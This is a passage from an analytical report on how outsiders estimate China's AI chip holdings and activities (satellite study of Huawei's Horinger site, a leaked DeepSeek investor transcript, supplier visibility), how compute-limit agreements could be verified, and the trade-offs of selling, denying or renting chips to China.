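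Cottier and Bye first had to decide which buildings contained AI chips. The campus has three zones with nearly identical three-storey buildings. AI servers use far more power and give off far more heat than ordinary ones, so they need many cooling units, which usually stand on the roof or beside the building. The northern zone had few of these units, so they left it out. That left four apparently complete buildings, two in the western zone and two in the southern.

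The next step was to turn cooling into electrical power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for data centres estimates the capacity of each unit from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. The power available to the computers is then

computer power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google data centre in Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. The model is usually less precise, and Epoch AI expects it to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 per cent of the time. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can ruin the result, as when the researchers took condensers at a Microsoft site for cooling towers and got an impossible 1.5 gigawatts.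 For the four buildings at Horinger the model gave 286 megawatts.

Cottier and Bye then looked for signs that the computers were running. One image showed what seemed to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite records the different colours. By August 2026 three of the four buildings seemed to be in operation. A local government notice indicated that the fourth was completed in September, and Epoch AI expects it to start up in late December, after three months of installing servers.

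A running building may still be partly empty. Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Huawei Horinger*, uses a reported occupancy rate of about 76 per cent for server racks in the Horinger area. This reduces the figure for all four buildings from 286 megawatts to about 216, of which the three in operation use about 170.

The images could not show which chips were using that power. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months earlier. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs, or 113,000 chips in all. At 170 megawatts, that is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the rest of the server and the network. They estimated the site's total capacity at 81,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

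The top of that interval is 3.9 times the bottom, about twice ChinaTalk's ratio for all Chinese-made chips. Errors at individual sites partly cancel out in a national total, so one site can be harder to estimate than a whole country. The national interval may also be too narrow.

Estimating the chip mix is the weakest step because it depends on sales estimates, which a count from space was supposed to replace. Cottier and Bye note that the site would have used about 11 per cent of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold, which is plausible. But this check relies on the same sales estimates, so it would catch only a large error, such as a site needing more chips than Huawei had made.

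Epoch AI projects that the fourth building will add 23,000 H100e with 46 megawatts of 910Cs, or 500 H100e per megawatt. It projects that a fifth, due in 2028, will add 37,000 H100e with 135 megawatts of the newer Ascend 950, or about 270 per megawatt. Someone who knew a building's power but assumed the wrong chip could misjudge its computing capacity by almost a factor of two.

Such estimates can be far off, as an American case shows. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of two large data centres, that Amazon had about 2.5 million of its Trainium2 AI chips. The following month Amazon disclosed that it had just over 1.4 million. The estimate was especially uncertain, largely because Epoch had to guess what share of Amazon's chips the two sites held. Anyone estimating China's total from a few large sites would face the same problem.

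### If Chinese firms stopped publishing

At Horinger, Chinese publications contributed to nearly every step, though some steps could do without them:

| Step | Evidence used at Horinger | Without Chinese publications |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the site and its owner | Satellite images, public announcements, Huawei documents | Images would still show the construction, but probably not who owned it |
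| Estimating its power | Cooling units in satellite images | Little change, unless the owner concealed the cooling |
| Checking that it is running | Moving fans, vapour, parked cars, a local government notice | Little change, but less exact starting dates |
| Estimating how full it is | A reported occupancy rate | Mostly guesswork |
| Identifying the chips | Estimated Huawei sales | Mostly guesswork once Huawei stops using foreign parts |
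| Converting them to H100e | Performance figures from Huawei | Tests on any chips that reach foreign laboratories |

Satellite images would still reveal a large site's power, which limits how many chips it can run. The cooling equipment that helps indicate this power can be hidden, but with difficulty. Amazon's standard buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious external fans, although Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power. In the United States, researchers can check their estimates against permits for backup generators and sometimes against drone footage that shows heat, but they would be unlikely to be able to fly drones over Inner Mongolia.

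Losing the information about chip models would do the most damage. Suppose that without it the capacity per megawatt were uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so that the top of its 90% interval was four times the bottom. If this error is independent of the others and all of them are roughly lognormal (as likely to double a figure as to halve it), the logarithms of the ratios combine like the sides of a right triangle:

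√((ln 3.9)² + (ln 4)²) ≈ 1.94, and e^1.94 ≈ 7

The interval for Horinger would then be about as wide as ChinaTalk's interval for smuggled chips. This slightly overstates the loss of precision, because the current interval already includes some uncertainty about the chips.

Studies of individual sites also cannot easily replace a national count. Cottier and Bye searched widely and found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. But data centres below 100 megawatts attract less attention and could together hold many chips. Epoch AI estimates that its database of mostly American sites covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true figure could be anywhere from 30 to 79 per cent.

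China publishes a national total for its AI computing capacity. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) cites data released at a Chinese industry conference that put this at 788 exaflops in June 2025, measured in 16-bit arithmetic, which equals the peak output of about 800,000 H100s. The total does not show which chips it includes, whether any were smuggled or how many are in use, and Beijing could stop releasing it at any time.

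Several smaller Chinese chipmakers plan to go public, which will require them to show investors what they sell, so their prospectuses may soon improve the count. Huawei, whose chips make up most of the total, has much less need to disclose its sales.

Foreign suppliers' records have partly made up for Huawei's lack of disclosure, but they are becoming less useful. In its longer report, Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign memory in 2026. To estimate how much more Huawei smuggles in, Epoch AI treats any above-normal monthly revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory as smuggling and converts that revenue into a quantity of memory at an assumed price. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

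Once China's AI chips use only Chinese-made memory and dies, the main foreign records left will be those of the companies that sell China chipmaking equipment. Besi, the leading maker of one kind of machine for bonding chips, reports its Chinese revenue every quarter. China's share of its sales rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter, which suggests that Chinese factories are preparing to stack chips on a large scale. EV Group, which makes a related machine that matters more to Huawei's plans, is private and publishes no accounts.

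## What about a self-reliant rival's AI work stays hidden?

Even an exact count of China's AI chips would not show what Chinese developers do with them. DeepSeek is a good test of how much outsiders can find out. It publishes detailed papers and lets anyone download its models, and journalists follow it closely. In July 2026, a transcript of a private meeting between its founder, Liang Wenfeng, and investors also spread online.

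The transcript is probably genuine but unreliable in its details. *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (姚, 2026) describes a 42-page document that speech-recognition software made from a recording dated 20 May. The document does not mark who is speaking, and the recording has not surfaced. A Chinese newspaper article, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), reports that an investor in DeepSeek confirmed the contents. Bloomberg could not verify them, and DeepSeek did not respond to either outlet.

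Some of the errors hide useful information. In the English version, The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), Liang says that catching up with the "office" level is fairly certain but that reaching the "MIS" level is only a goal. The translators took "MIS" to be a DeepSeek training tool. More probably, the software mistranscribed Opus and Mythos, two Anthropic models, which would mean Liang was telling investors which American models he expected to match.

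### Who controls the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole, but not to specific companies.

Outsiders have estimated DeepSeek's chip holdings from press reports and industry gossip. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites an estimate by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had at least 10,000 each of Nvidia's A100, H100 and H800 chips and 30,000 H20s. That equals about 28,000 H100s in computing power. More than a year later, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors it had 20,000 "H-equivalent" chips, according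 to 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). The figures are fairly close, but the summary does not define "H-equivalent", and Liang was raising money to buy more chips.

Nvidia sold the A100s, H800s and H20s legally in China, so it could have known about them if its resellers named the buyer. It had no such record of the H100s, which were never legal there. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* says that after The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips in "phantom data centers", Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of them.

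Huawei's sales records are even less accessible. The leak revealed that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang explained that those companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

The American government has sources of its own. In February 2026 a senior official said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington bans from China, and that the chips were probably in Inner Mongolia. According to Deccan Herald's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official would not say how the government knew. An informant or an intercepted message could have revealed this, but the public cannot check.

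### What is being trained

DeepSeek used to disclose its AI work in detail in its papers. When it released V3 in December 2024, it reported that training had taken 2.788 million hours of H800 time, or about two months on 2,000 chips. CSIS found the claim plausible because many of the model's design choices suit the H800, whose connections to other chips Nvidia had slowed to comply with American rules. Such design choices are harder to fake than a statement about which chips were used.

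The figure still left out most of the work. Gregory Allen, an AI policy researcher, told Congress that it covered only the final, successful run and not the hundreds of experiments before it. A company that publishes its best run reveals little about the approaches it tried and abandoned.

DeepSeek disclosed less about V4, which it released in April 2026. Anyone can download and test the model, but outsiders still do not know which chips trained it. The newsletter zerofuturetech, in *DeepSeek V4*, notes that the model's paper does not state which chips did the pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from trillions of words. Other accounts conflict with each other. The American official named Nvidia's Blackwell chips, while ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) describes the company as stuck with Nvidia's older Hopper chips. Reuters later reported that Huawei's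 chips had done some of the training, but not which stage. The official had also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical traces of American chips from the model.

A few disclosed numbers can sometimes reveal others. The Chinese delivery company Meituan announced in 2026 that it had trained a model, LongCat 2.0, on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, but did not say which ones. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, started from a standard approximation for the computation a training run needs:

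operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) at a time, and Meituan reported training it on 35 trillion tokens (pieces of text). The run therefore took about 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion, or 10²⁵, operations. Meituan also mentioned that each chip had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 chips, which have at least 112 gigabytes, and suggests the older 910B or something similar. Cunningham estimates that the final run took about 33 days on those chips.

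That estimate depends on how efficiently the chips worked, which Meituan did not disclose. Published models also reveal little about their training data. DeepSeek describes V4's data only in broad categories, such as public information from the internet and material licensed from third parties.

### How well the hardware works

Nvidia can test its own chips and learn about their shortcomings from customers' complaints. Chinese developers who have problems with Huawei's Ascend chips complain to Huawei, so American suppliers don't receive that information.

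Independent researchers reveal some of this work. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Huawei's Ascend chips, describes the software that lets them run vLLM, a widely used program for serving AI models. Huawei's version replaces large parts of the original and offers only some of the features available on Nvidia chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers post-training, the refinement of a model after its initial training, for the V4 family on a large Ascend system. These papers help outsiders judge what the chips can do, but they include only what their authors chose to publish.

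Liang told investors that his 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's latest. Cunningham finds this four-to-one ratio reasonable for answering users' questions, but estimates that training takes eight to ten Huawei chips for each Nvidia chip. Liang also said that training a model as big as the world's largest would take 50,000 Nvidia GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s; Cunningham's estimate would raise the Huawei figure to between 400,000 and 500,000. Liang knew the hardware first-hand, whereas Cunningham relied on a theoretical model and published results. But Liang was also trying to reassure investors, who asked more about training on Chinese chips than about anything else.

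### What is failing and what is planned

Companies seldom publish papers about failed training runs, so outsiders learned from the press that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train on Huawei's chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese regulators had encouraged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. The Chinese outlet 36Kr later reported a serious training failure in mid-2025 and quoted an insider who said staff disagreed about the direction of training. By that account, the move to Huawei's chips also helped delay V4.

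These reports revealed that training on Huawei's Ascend chips was going badly, which no paper had disclosed, but they did not explain why. A foreign engineer at DeepSeek could have seen whether the chips overheated, lost their connections to each other or made arithmetic errors. These faults have different remedies, so an outsider who cannot tell them apart cannot say how soon Huawei will fix them.

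The leak also gave a more candid account of DeepSeek's research, which a chip supplier would not have learned from the company's orders. Liang said that the next big step was continual learning, in which models keep learning after release, and that DeepSeek had many promising ideas but had not made any of them work. He also said that half of the core researchers were labelling data by hand, because DeepSeek could not afford to buy as much good data as American companies do.

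Liang was also less optimistic with investors than DeepSeek had been in public. The V4 paper put the model three to six months behind the best in the world, but according to the summary of the transcript, Liang told investors that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the United States. The two figures may measure different things. Liang also had a reason to make the gap look large, since he blamed it on a shortage of chips and was asking for money.

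Some plans are public. When DeepSeek released V4, it said it expected to cut the price sharply once Huawei shipped its new Ascend systems in volume later in the year, revealing which hardware it was waiting for. Recruitment can also reveal plans. According to 36Kr, DeepSeek's recruiters visited dormitories at Peking University looking for students of Chinese to staff a new marketing unit. An advertisement for engineers who know Ascend's software would be a similar clue about its hardware.

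### Would a supplier have known?

China's turn to its own chips explains little of this ignorance, because a chip seller sees what customers order but not how they use it. If DeepSeek buys 10,000 Nvidia chips outright and runs them with its own staff, Nvidia doesn't learn whether they are training a new model or sitting idle. Replacing them with Huawei's Ascend chips would hide little more than the order.

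The reply is weaker when the seller's engineers help the customer. In a January 2026 letter, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP described Nvidia records showing that its staff had worked with DeepSeek on an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware" (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026). The letter also quotes an internal report that V3 had needed only 2.788 million H800 hours. That sentence is in the summary of DeepSeek's published paper, so it may show only that Nvidia's staff had read the paper. The joint work is better evidence of what Nvidia knew, because engineers who help to speed up a training run have to know roughly what the model looks like and where it is slow.

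That contact had the same drawback as IBM's at Intourist, since Nvidia's help made DeepSeek more efficient. Nvidia also didn't learn from it who would use the results. It treated DeepSeek as an ordinary civilian customer, and researchers later found procurement records showing that Chinese military bodies were adopting DeepSeek's models. Because DeepSeek gives its models away, even its own staff may not have known about every military user.

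Developers usually give Nvidia and AMD a new model before its release so that the chipmakers can tune their software to it. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* (2026) reports that DeepSeek gave V4 to Huawei and Cambricon instead. The American chipmakers lost only some advance notice, because anyone could download V4 on the day it came out, but they would have lost more if DeepSeek had kept the model closed.

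The reply fails altogether for rented computing and hosted models, because their suppliers can watch a customer's activity as it happens. ChinaTalk estimates that more than a third of the computing capacity Chinese companies use is rented abroad. If those companies moved that work to Ascend chips at home, foreign hosts could no longer see when large training runs start or how long they last. Outsiders therefore lose more knowledge when a rival's own chips replace rented ones than when they replace purchased ones.

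### Disclosure that could end

Most of what outsiders know about DeepSeek's technology comes from DeepSeek itself. Liang told investors that he would keep releasing even the strongest models, and he has commercial reasons to. He prices DeepSeek's own service so low that other companies cannot profit by running the same models. However, ChinaTalk describes Chinese developers as recently moving away from open release. Beijing could also forbid publication, particularly if it decided that the papers were helping American officials choose what to restrict.

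If a developer sold a closed model to the public, foreigners could still open accounts and test how good it was. But they would no longer have the design details that analysts use to infer a model's hardware and cost. A model built for the Chinese military might never be released to the public.

Leaks are even less dependable. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reports that within days of this leak, DeepSeek told prospective investors it was suspending its next funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports. ChinaTalk adds that he put off plans to list the company on the stock market. A listing would have required a prospectus, with figures that DeepSeek could be punished for falsifying, so the leak may have delayed a better source. A state laboratory has no investors who could leak a meeting and will never issue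 a prospectus, so outsiders would have to rely on defectors, informants and intercepted messages, and governments rarely share what they learn from these.

### Checking a declaration

These gaps would matter most if governments agreed to limit AI computing. Several researchers have drafted such agreements, usually because they fear that very capable AI could cause a catastrophe. Each country would declare its chips, and a checker would compare the declaration with an estimate of what the country had made and imported.

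ChinaTalk estimates the computing capacity available to China at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A separate estimate, based on how much computing China's models need, also came to about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk is confident in that figure only to within an order of magnitude. If China declared 2.8 million H100e, it could keep another 2 million undeclared and the total would still fall within the first estimate's interval.

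That somewhat overstates the problem. About 1 million of the 2.8 million H100e are in other countries, which would have to declare them. ChinaTalk's figures for the chips inside China add up to 1.8 million, and the upper ends of their intervals add up to 3.0 million, so a declaration could leave out 1.2 million and still look honest. If the errors in those figures are independent, the total is unlikely to be as high as 3.0 million, and the amount that could go undeclared falls to perhaps 0.9 million.

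Much smaller amounts would be enough to break an agreement. One per cent of 2.8 million is 28,000 H100e. Running at 40 per cent of their peak, they could perform

28,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.14 million seconds ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

in about 25 days. Cunningham estimates that the pre-training of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, took about that much. The experiments before such a run would need several times more, but the same chips could do them over a few months. No outside estimate is likely to come within 1 per cent of the truth, so this kind of comparison could expose only cheating on an enormous scale.

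Satellite searches might not find the hidden chips, because they could be spread across small data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI projects 500 H100e per megawatt for 910Cs at Huawei's Horinger site. At that density, 28,000 H100e would fit into six buildings of under 10 megawatts each. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that sites with about 5,000 chips each might be able to train one model together. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of looking for secret data centres.

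### What factory inspections would have to replace

Nvidia and TSMC already have, outside China, much of the records that such a system needs for an American chip. If a Huawei Ascend chip were made entirely from Chinese parts, inspectors would have to create those records inside the plants of SMIC, which makes Huawei's most advanced chips in China, and at the firms that supply memory and assemble the finished product.

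Inspectors could not establish a plant's chip output just by counting the silicon wafers that go in, because many of the dies on a wafer do not work and the plant could understate how many do. Suppose a plant processes 5,000 wafers a month with room for 60 dies on each, or 300,000 dies in all. If it declares that 40 per cent work, it should have 120,000 good dies, enough for 60,000 two-die 910Cs. If 50 per cent actually work, it can make 75,000 and hide 15,000 every month, or about 11,000 H100e. Inspectors would have to watch the plant test its dies, record a serial number for each finished chip and follow the chip to a declared data centre. They would also need to see broken chips destroyed, or the plant could report working ones as scrap.

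Koopmanschap and Barten consider this kind of tracking feasible because so few companies make advanced chips. If a plant's operator refused tracking, an agreement could require the plant to stop production. But the companies they list, such as TSMC, ASML and the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory, are all outside China. A self-reliant China would add its own plants to that list. Inspectors could probably find these plants, since advanced chip factories are at present too big and complex to hide. But they would need Beijing's permission to enter. Koopmanschap and Barten analyse only technical feasibility, not questions of sovereignty.

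Inspections also cannot count chips made before they began. Inspectors could compare a plant's old production logs with its wafer purchases and with the chips in declared data centres, but the owner could have altered the logs. Scher and Thiergart think interviews and whistleblower protection would probably work well, and these may be the best way to find chips made before the agreement. If inspectors tracked all new production, the stock of untracked chips would at least stop growing.

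They would then have to check what the declared chips were doing, which chip sellers could never do. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), provides for continuous monitoring of declared sites, including their power, heat and network traffic. It would also allow limits on the connections between chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. Such a group could run a model that answers users' questions but could not efficiently join a large training run, which needs constant traffic between chips.

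China would have good reason to hesitate before letting inspectors into its chip factories. Inspectors would need to know the share of dies that work, which is among a chipmaker's most closely guarded figures. Washington could use the same figure to judge how badly the Chinese chipmaker SMIC needed better machines, and so which exports to block next.

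## Is a rival's dependence worth preserving?

A supplier that keeps selling to a rival retains some intelligence about it and can threaten to cut off supply, but the goods also make the rival more capable. The United States has three broad options for AI chips: sell them to China, deny them to China, or let Chinese companies rent them in data centres outside China. It has tried all three in the past few years, sometimes applying different policies to different chips at the same time.

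### How to measure leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman addressed this problem in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). According to *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), an essay by the economists Christopher Clayton, Matteo Maggiori and Jesse Schreger, Hirschman examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade to gain as much leverage as possible over its neighbours. He argued that trade can be politically harmful even when both sides choose it and benefit from it, because each then has something to lose if the other withdraws.

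How much it would lose depends on what else it could do. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, credit Hirschman with the idea that a country's dependence turns on how well it could replace a trading partner. Leverage is then a difference:

leverage = what the buyer has with supply − what it has under its best alternative

Suppose a rival has 100 units of computing power with imported chips and would have 60 without them. It would lose 40 units in a cutoff. If its own chipmakers later become able to supply 90 units, it would lose only 10. Sales figures might not show the change, because the rival could go on importing 40 units even though it could now make 30 of them at home. The smaller loss also limits what the supplier can demand, since the rival has no reason to make a concession that would hurt it more than losing 10 units.

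A supplier's government can increase its leverage by also closing off the rival's alternatives. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, trace a dominant country's power to its ability to coordinate threats across different economic relationships. Suppose a rival has 100 units and would still have 90 if it lost only the ability to buy chips, because it would rent some instead, or only the ability to rent them, because it would buy more. Either threat alone puts 10 units at risk. Making both threats together puts 40 at risk, because the rival would be left with 60.

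The supplier would also suffer from a cutoff. Bhattathiripad and Veetil therefore define power as the capacity to harm a trading partner more than oneself. They modelled a break in trade between every pair of 80 economies and found that in the median pair, one side lost more than four times as much as the other, relative to its size. By this measure, the United States lost less than each of its partners, including China. But the model covers all trade at once, and a country that would lose less overall may still badly need one particular good. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) attributes Washington's softer technology policy partly to fear of China's rare-earth controls.

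The example of 100 and 60 units also leaves out time. A buyer keeps the chips it already owns, so it loses none of them on the first day of a sales ban. If the 40 imported units last five years and wear out evenly, the buyer loses about 8 in the first year and the full 40 only after five. If it rents the 40 units instead, the host can cut off all of them at once.

### Why threats wear leverage out

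The more likely a buyer thinks a cutoff is, the more reason it has to prepare for one. In the example, a programme that raises domestic supply from 60 units to 90 would save the rival 30 units in a cutoff. If the rival puts the chance of a cutoff at 10 per cent, the programme saves it 3 units on average, and at 50 per cent it saves 15. If the programme costs 8 units, it is worthwhile only in the second case. A threat that makes a cutoff seem much more likely can therefore persuade the rival to build the factories, which remain even if the supplier later withdraws the threat.

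Stockpiling is quicker. Governments usually give companies some time to comply with new controls, and buyers can use that time to order more. Chinese buyers did so before the 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory took effect, and Huawei was still using its stockpile in 2026.

Both sides try to change what happens if supply stops. *Comment on Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics* (2026) describes geoeconomics as bargaining in which power depends on this "outside option", which countries can manipulate. A supplier can worsen the buyer's option with threats, while the buyer can improve it with subsidies, stockpiles and new suppliers. The supplier can also promise something better, such as a faster chip, in return for a concession. If the buyer trusts the promise, it has less reason to prepare for a cutoff. Chinese officials had little reason to trust Washington after its reversals over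 the H20 chip.

### The case for selling

American officials defended sales of the H20 and later the H200 partly as a way to keep China dependent. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, and the administration said H200 sales would discourage Huawei from redoubling its efforts. Jensen Huang lobbied President Trump to allow more sales. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, he argued that American companies competing abroad would help hold back Chinese rivals.

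There is a serious argument for selling Nvidia's chips to Chinese laboratories. Engineers who have written their software for these chips need time and money to move it to Huawei's. Every laboratory that switches gives Huawei revenue and reports of problems, both of which help it improve its next chip. If sales keep the best Chinese laboratories on Nvidia's chips, Huawei improves more slowly and American leverage lasts longer. Washington could then save the threat of a cutoff for a serious crisis. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia after it failed to train a model on Huawei's chips suggests that Chinese laboratories do depend on Nvidia.

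Allowing sales also gives the government information, because applicants for H200 licences have to disclose who will use the chips. In the Federal Register (2026), BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they might succeed. When refusal is nearly automatic, they have little reason to tell the government about a prospective Chinese customer. BIS would still have trouble checking what happened after delivery.

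The argument about Huawei depends on Huawei losing customers to Nvidia. For now, Huawei cannot make enough chips for the customers it has. It allotted DeepSeek fewer chips than it sold to larger companies, so an American chip sold to DeepSeek probably adds to China's total without taking a sale from Huawei. Beijing also protects part of the market. Bresnick reports that it told data-centre operators to get more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and told Chinese chip factories to get half their tools domestically.

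A very large sale could even reduce leverage. Chips remain useful for years, so a rival that stockpiles several years' supply can hold out longer if the supplier threatens to stop selling.

### The case for denying

Imported chips add to a rival's capability as soon as they are installed, whereas the supplier may never use the leverage or information it gains from selling them. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimates that if Nvidia exported 3 million of its H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Divided equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the chips would be enough for each company to build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating.

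McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 1 million AI chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million for 2026, equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100 but faster memory, so 3 million H200s would be more than three times Huawei's 2026 output. If that output doubled every year, it would reach the equivalent of 1.8 million H100s in 2027 and 3.5 million in 2028. The higher estimate therefore doesn't change McGuire's date.

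The assumption of 3 million exports is weaker. BIS's January 2026 rule limits a chip's shipments to China to half the number shipped to US customers. Nvidia would have needed to ship 6 million H200s to US customers to reach McGuire's figure, but by October 2025 it had shipped only 4 million Hopper chips of all models outside China. Even 1 million H200s would have exceeded Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output that year. Because Beijing held back most approvals, Nvidia's reported sales amounted to perhaps 80,000 chips by late October, about 9 per cent of Huawei's estimated output.

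McGuire thought Beijing had refused the H20 to bargain for a better chip. That explanation became less convincing when Washington offered the H200 and Beijing blocked most of those too, although Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwells.

Beijing's refusals also strengthen the case for denial by suggesting that China will pursue self-reliance whatever Washington does. Bresnick argues that China is buying American chips where it needs them while building its own industry, and that a temporary easing of controls does not change this. Chinese leaders know that Washington could stop sales at any time. On this view, sales cannot preserve dependence for long, but they can help Chinese developers while domestic chips are scarce.

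Some of the benefit would reach the Chinese military. Bresnick cites a CSET study of thousands of its procurement documents. They include requests for AI to control drone swarms, identify targets and help commanders make decisions, and they repeatedly mention DeepSeek's models. He concedes that some of these uses, especially in computer vision, do not need advanced chips, and treats export controls as a way to gain time.

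Denial is also imperfect, because some goods are smuggled. In *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), SemiAnalysis compares Chinese and Taiwanese trade statistics. China reports importing servers from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. Taiwan records where a shipment is going, while China records where the goods were made, so a server that travels through Malaysia can appear only in the Chinese figures. Those figures include ordinary servers, which are legal. But the shipments recorded in Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, and SemiAnalysis infers from such prices that many contained AI chips. Outsiders can learn something about smuggling from such a gap without the sellers' help, as long as China publishes the figures.

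Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips matter less than they used to because developers find ways to do more with fewer. DeepSeek, for example, trained its models unusually cheaply. But a developer with more chips can use the same methods, and McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called a lack of computing power its biggest constraint.

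Sellers and deniers disagree mainly about how sales affect Chinese production. Suppose China can make 60 units of computing power now and, without imports, would make 90 in several years. Sellers believe that importing 40 units would keep domestic output at 60, while deniers believe it would reach 90 anyway.

| Effect of sales on Chinese production | Computing power with sales | Computing power without sales | Gain from sales |
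|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it at 60 | 60 + 40 = 100 | 90 | 10 |
| None | 90 + 40 = 130 | 90 | 40 |

In both cases China would be using 40 imported units that a cutoff could eventually take away. To gain that leverage, the supplier would make China 10 units stronger if the sellers are right, and 40 if the deniers are. Before the 2022 controls, Chinese chipmakers struggled to win customers from Nvidia, which supports the sellers' view. Now that Beijing reserves half the market for Chinese chipmakers and Huawei sells all it can make, the deniers' assumption is probably closer to true, at least for the next few years.

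### The case for renting

Renting out chips seems to avoid the main drawbacks of selling them. The chips stay in the host's data center, so the customer cannot stockpile them or move them to a military laboratory. The host sees much more of the customer's activity than a chip seller would. It can also cut off one customer without an embargo on a whole country, which makes the threat of a cutoff more believable.

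Chatham House favours controls of this kind. It suggests limiting the computing power available for training, checking who uses advanced systems through the cloud, and restricting which queries they can run and at what scale. A rival would find this combination harder to get around than a ban on chip exports alone. But the countries that host the computers would have to cooperate, or customers would move to the one with the weakest rules.

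The drawback is that a rented chip trains a model as well as a purchased one. Once training is over, the customer can copy the finished model home, probably within hours, and the host cannot take it back. A cutoff would immediately interrupt the service of a company that uses rented chips to answer its users' questions, but a company that has just finished training would lose only its next model. The host therefore has the least leverage just after training, when the customer has gained the most.

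Renting also made it easier to get around the chip controls. Tang and Tran call remote access a path of least resistance for buyers that cannot import the chips. By ChinaTalk's central estimate, Chinese companies rent more computing capacity abroad than Chinese-made chips provide.

### The November 2026 rule on renting chips

American law was slow to address this because, as Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes, providing computing power over a network did not count as an export for nearly twenty years. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, therefore controls the chips themselves. TechSpot reports that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and the Commerce Department issued it. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to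 a data centre abroad if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. BIS will decide each application on its merits.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 16,000, and the threshold is equivalent to

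12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s

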